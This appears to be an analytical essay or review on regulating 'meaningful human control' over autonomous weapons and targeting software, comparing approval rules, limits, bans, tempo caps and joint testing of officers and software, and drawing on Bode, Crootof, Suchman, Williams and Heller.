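| Rule | Military lorries destroyed | Civilian vehicles destroyed |
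|---|---|---|
| Approval by a careful officer | 180 | 2 |
| Approval by a hurried officer | 180 | 16 |
| Limits, with the road closed | 49 | 1 |
| Limits, but civilians still use the road | 45 | 5 |
| Ban on the weapon | Depends on what the army uses instead | Depends on what the army uses instead |

If the causal claim is true, the army can obey the approval rule and still destroy anywhere from 2 to 16 civilian vehicles. The limits don't depend on an officer's attention, but they let most of the military lorries through. If planners wrongly believe the road is empty, the cap on attacks still limits the number of mistakes.

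Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) argues that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee meaningful human control. In the valley, a ban would guarantee that a person approved each attack. But the army could comply by keeping the software and having the hurried officer approve its selections, and the attacks would again destroy 16 civilian vehicles.

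If the constitutive claim is true, the approval rule covers only part of what made the decision. A software update could double the error rate, and nobody would have to approve the new combination of officer and software. Limits work equally well whoever the agent is, as long as the law specifies who must set them. A ban becomes harder to word, because if every armed soldier already forms a hybrid with a weapon, banning "weapons that act without a human" requires a further test, such as whether a person chose the particular vehicle.

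If the conceptual claim is true, "approve" could come to mean a single click while the treaty's wording stayed the same. A limit of 50 attacks is harder to weaken than a rule that the number be "limited", because the meaning of 50 won't change. A ban also holds up better if it describes the weapon instead of the human role. But under Britain's narrow 2017 definition of "autonomous", a ban on autonomous weapons would have prohibited very little.

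### Control over a system's whole life

The hurried officer depends on decisions that other people made months earlier. Engineers chose the images from which the software learned, testers accepted an error rate of one in ten, and a commander decided how many officers would check the results. Bode therefore favours models that consider everyone involved with a system, from research and testing through use and later evaluation to retirement. In notes for a UN meeting in Geneva in June, Bode (2026) calls human agency an "under-recognized dimension" of judgement and control.

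Bode's January 2025 policy brief makes four recommendations. Governments and armed forces should recognise that combining people with machines does not simply add up their strengths. They should map where their practices leave more or less room for human choice. They should then decide which shifts towards the machine they can accept. Bode suggests, for example, that a large role for software may be less of a problem in processing data than in nominating targets. Finally, they should turn those decisions into principles, practical guidelines and training.

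The most useful recommendation is to decide openly which shifts are acceptable, because officials must then commit themselves before a practice becomes normal. The mapping is harder because Bode's spectrum has no units. An army could start with things it can count, such as how often its officers reject the software's mistakes. Because the army would be judging itself, someone outside it should see the results.

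Bode has since worked with Anna Nadibaidze to make the idea more concrete. Their *Map of Practices* (Nadibaidze and Bode, 2025) collects ways to preserve human agency. According to SIPRI, they drew on surveys, interviews and workshops, and grouped the results into eight themes, including options to intervene, training, testing and continuous feedback. A toolkit for policymakers, developers and users followed in January 2026.

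One version of life-cycle control would move most of the human role to before a weapon is used. Williams (2021), in *Locating LAWS*, describes a proposal for "meaningful human certification" by Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy pilot. Cummings doubts that people can exercise meaningful control when they must judge a target quickly under pressure, and thinks they have better opportunities to do so while a weapon is in development.

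That is plausible for a weapon with a narrow task. But Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, give a good reason not to rely on early decisions alone. They object to a Dutch proposal that commanders could exercise control when they plan an attack. Control at that stage can work when the target is a bridge at a known location, but it works badly for a weapon that circles an area for hours looking for targets, because the conditions that justified its launch may no longer hold when it attacks.

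### Regulating the operator and the machine together

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, identify a mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists of what people and machines do best. Lawmakers fall into it when they worry about an algorithm's weaknesses and add a person to the process without asking how the two will work together. More than 40 government policies in the United States require human involvement in algorithms or oversight of them.

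Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to begin by stating what role the human should serve. A person meant to correct errors needs the power to change the result, while one meant to justify the decision needs to understand it but may not need the power to change it. A "liability sponge", who is there to take the blame, needs only to be present, though Crootof and colleagues suspect that designers will be reluctant to admit using people this way. The right role also depends on the target. Many people think that respect for human dignity requires a human decision when the target is a suspect on a list, but this concern doesn't apply when the target is an incoming missile.

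American safety rules show how detailed such regulation can be. Designers of automatic train-control systems must ensure that operators don't rely on the machine too much, get adequate warning before they have to act, and learn what the automation did and why. The rules even limit displays to seven colours. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an instrument wrongly showed that an open valve was closed, regulators required better control rooms. Their interface guidelines are now 563 pages long. Makers of some medical devices must show through testing and analysis that the intended users can operate the devices effectively.

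A similar test for targeting software would assess officers and software together. Officers like those who will use the software could work through 1,000 recorded cases on the real display and at the expected pace, with 100 of the software's recommendations wrong. If the officers approved 80 of the wrong ones, the combination would fail, even if the software had passed its own test and the officers had done well without it. The army would have to repeat the test after a major update or if it reduced the time for each target. The experts' December 2025 draft omits the reduction in time.

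Railway rules also require companies to document their assumptions about human performance in a form they can later compare with experience. A similar requirement for autonomous weapons would help if the conceptual claim is true. An army might write down that each officer will have two minutes per target. If the logs later showed 20 seconds, it would have to restore the two minutes or openly defend the lower figure.

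Training and good displays can fail if an organisation punishes people for using their judgement. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before they prescribe opioids. The company behind it says that its score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis, but doctors who overrule the score risk prosecution. An officer whose superiors count approvals per shift is under similar pressure to defer to the machine.

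Teaching operators to distrust machines is not a reliable solution either. The captain of the destroyer USS John S. McCain had learned to distrust the ship's faulty navigation system, so he often used a backup manual mode. That mode switched off safeguards, which helped make the ship's 2017 collision possible.

Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of regulation is expensive and that their examples come from closely supervised industries. War adds two difficulties. Unlike train operators, weapon operators face enemies who try to deceive them, so a test will probably understate the number of mistakes. Few armies would let foreign inspectors watch their targeting staff the way civilian inspectors can visit a nuclear plant, so states are more likely to run such tests themselves than to accept international ones.

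### Limits on tempo

Suchman argues that "human-machine teaming" works only if the system leaves people the time they need, which limits how far an army can automate. A regulator could express this as a limit on output. If ten officers each spend five hours a day reading files, and a proper review takes 15 minutes, they can review 200 files a day. If the software produces 1,000 names a day, the army has to assign 40 more officers or leave 800 names alone.

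Inspectors can check such a limit from records more easily than they can check whether an officer deliberated. The limit doesn't guarantee good judgement, because an officer could leave a file open for 15 minutes without reading it. But it would stop an army from making a proper review impossible and then relying on the officer's signature.

Armies will object that a slower force may lose to a faster one, and speed matters far more for missile defence than for a list of suspects. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore reject a single rule for all weapons. Under their proposal, a person would by default select each target or choose among targets that the software suggests, unless states agreed on an exception. A person would only need to approve the software's selection if commanders had already chosen the targets during planning, and would only need to supervise with a veto if the system was purely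 defensive, such as Israel's Iron Dome. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as learning or operating in swarms, would count in favour of the default.

States would also have to tell one another which exceptions they were using, so that an army could not quietly apply an exception for defensive systems like Iron Dome to an offensive weapon. But the default is less demanding than it looks, because an officer who picks one name from a list of five depends on the software for all five and may be no more careful than an officer who approves a single name. The causal claim is therefore a reason to test and time the stricter arrangements too.

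### A floor under "meaningful human control"

*A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof 2016) addresses the risk that some of these rules could make war more dangerous for civilians if states applied them everywhere. Crootof thinks the phrase "meaningful human control" is usefully vague, because states can agree on a principle first and settle its details through practice, as they already do with the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons. But one state might require human approval of every action, another might require only a human veto, and a third might count the original programming as control.

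Crootof therefore proposes that any interpretation of human control must at least respect the existing duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. A requirement of human control can add to these duties but must not undermine them. States should reject any definition that puts human control first even when this increases the risk to soldiers and civilians.

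The criticism is aimed mainly at a strict definition of human control from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on robotic weapons. The definition requires commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a way to abort an attack quickly. Crootof cites the reply that people have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. A precision-guided missile might fail to meet the definition even when it would kill fewer civilians than a piloted bomber.

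The proposal guards well against rules that value human involvement for its own sake. It protects less well against a falling standard, because armies influence what counts as a "feasible" precaution. It also doesn't settle whether a rule is acceptable when it protects civilians but adds to soldiers' risk. For example, troops who wait to confirm that a lorry is military may endanger themselves but save a civilian driver. Few limits on tempo would be acceptable if any added risk to soldiers ruled them out, but most would be if they were ruled out only for adding to the risk for soldiers and civilians alike.

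Crootof also denies that a control requirement would close the responsibility gap. International criminal law punishes wilful acts, and a well-trained commander could deploy a well-tested weapon that still caused terrible harm. Crootof proposes a system of "war torts", which would recognise when states are at fault and compensate victims without anyone having to prove a crime.

### Whose idea of control?

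All these proposals leave lawyers, engineers and officers to set the standard. Williams argues that the debate relies on a narrow theory of knowledge, in which the human in "human control" is a detached, rational individual modelled on a white Western man, and only military, legal and technical expertise counts. The debate leaves out the people most likely to live under these weapons, many of whom have already lived under drones. Williams found no interest in what these people would count as adequate control, or which tasks they would let a machine do.

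Williams also points to Daoist, Confucian and Andean traditions in which people exist as moral beings through their relationships. Only one work in Williams's survey consciously drew on a non-Western perspective, and it used the African idea of ubuntu merely to support an existing legal right to dignity.

Diplomats from Brazil, Sri Lanka, South Africa and other states have long taken part in the Geneva talks, and many have argued from humanitarian law. Williams replies that they have had to work within that framework. This is partly fair, because a diplomat in Geneva can't stand in for a villager who has lived under drones. But it would be a mistake to discount the diplomats' legal arguments as borrowed, since they may use them because they find them convincing.

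Williams offers a research agenda and deliberately does not predict what affected people would say. They might want a ban, or they might prefer an accurate machine to a frightened soldier. There are practical reasons to ask them. A local resident may know that the armed men at a gathering are wedding guests, which nobody could tell from a score. People outside the army also aren't used to its routines, so they could help notice when a standard has fallen.

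Rules about weapons usually take the war for granted, but in a chapter for the volume that Bächle and Bareis edited, Suchman thinks that meaningful human control should include democratic control over whether to fight. Her example is the invasion of Iraq, which went ahead despite huge protests around the world. In early 2003 Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked an American request for help spying on UN delegates. The spying was meant to help win a vote for war. The British government charged Gun, then dropped the case after her lawyer threatened to challenge the war's legal basis in court.

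The example shows that soldiers can be in full control of their weapons in a war that the public could not stop. But it has little to do with autonomous weapons, and a treaty on particular weapons is poorly suited to regulating the decision to go to war. A narrower version would fit targeting software better. Parliaments could require armies to report how many recommendations their systems make, how long officers spend on each and how many they reject. Legislators could then debate these figures, which determine how much control there is.

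### Do theories of agency support any particular rule?

Relational theories have supported very different policies. Weber and Suchman use one to strengthen the case against automating weapons. Bode uses a similar theory to argue for mapping, guidelines and training. An American official whom Bode quotes thinks that people and machines together can do things that neither can do alone, and therefore wants formations of soldiers and robots that are "more capable than the sum of either the human or robotic elements".

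The disagreement over a ban comes from premises other than theories of agency. Suchman supports a ban because she thinks no machine can reliably tell civilians from combatants. People could accept or reject that claim whether they share her view of agency or believe that only individuals have it. Her theory is still useful to regulators as a reason to examine the whole arrangement of people and machines and not just the weapon, but it doesn't settle what they should forbid.

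Most of the practical proposals depend only on the causal claim, and none depends on a machine sharing authorship of a decision. If working with software can make officers less careful, that justifies testing officers and software together, limiting the tempo of operations, and placing duties on the people who design and buy the system. Limits on targets and areas don't depend on the causal claim, because they would be useful when the software made mistakes even if its operators were perfectly independent. Written records of what operators were supposed to do become more valuable if the conceptual claim is true.

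One reason to leave shared authorship entirely out of the law is that if agency belongs to a whole network, a minister can say after a massacre that no single person decided. Life-cycle control can be misused in the same way, because the people responsible for each stage can blame another. Bode is aware of the opposite injustice, the "moral crumple zone", in which a person is blamed for a failure they had little control over.

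A treaty could reduce both risks by requiring a named person to sign for each major decision. In the valley, one official would answer for accepting software that was wrong one time in ten, and another for giving officers so little time. Each person remains responsible even when others are too.

### Are people a good enough standard?

Some defenders of autonomous weapons think the concern for human control rests on too flattering a picture of people. Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) challenges critics who object to these weapons because they aren't human. Soldiers are often exhausted, frightened or angry, and some take revenge, so Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* compares how well machines and soldiers can obey the laws of war.

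That comparison is fair, and the evidence on hurried operators partly supports Heller. The same evidence also counts against assuming that a machine is safe because a stressed person is beside it. But armies have options besides an exhausted soldier or an autonomous weapon, such as giving an officer more time or confining a weapon to places without civilians. A software flaw can also recur in every copy of a machine until somebody finds it, whereas one soldier's bad judgement may affect only one patrol.

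Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic replied to Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025). In earlier work that Bode cites, they argued that AI makes killing more systematic and routine, which weakens the moral agency of those who do it. If they are right, a machine could make fewer mistakes per attack and still cause more deaths, because its users would attack more often. A fair comparison therefore has to count total harm as well as the error rate.

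If an autonomous weapon did better on both counts in realistic tests, the case against it would have to rest on something other than accuracy. Amoroso and Tamburrini offer an argument based on dignity: a person facing a machine can't appeal to the attacker's humanity. This argument doesn't depend on whether machines change their operators.

Others argue that existing law is enough. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) made this argument in *Out of the Loop*, an early reply to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban. The laws of war would make many reckless uses of an autonomous weapon illegal.

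Other fields regulate the working conditions of people who make dangerous decisions. Pilots have a duty to fly safely, but aviation authorities also limit their hours, because a tired pilot may not notice that their judgement has declined. A limit on how many targets one officer may approve in a shift would rest on the same reasoning.
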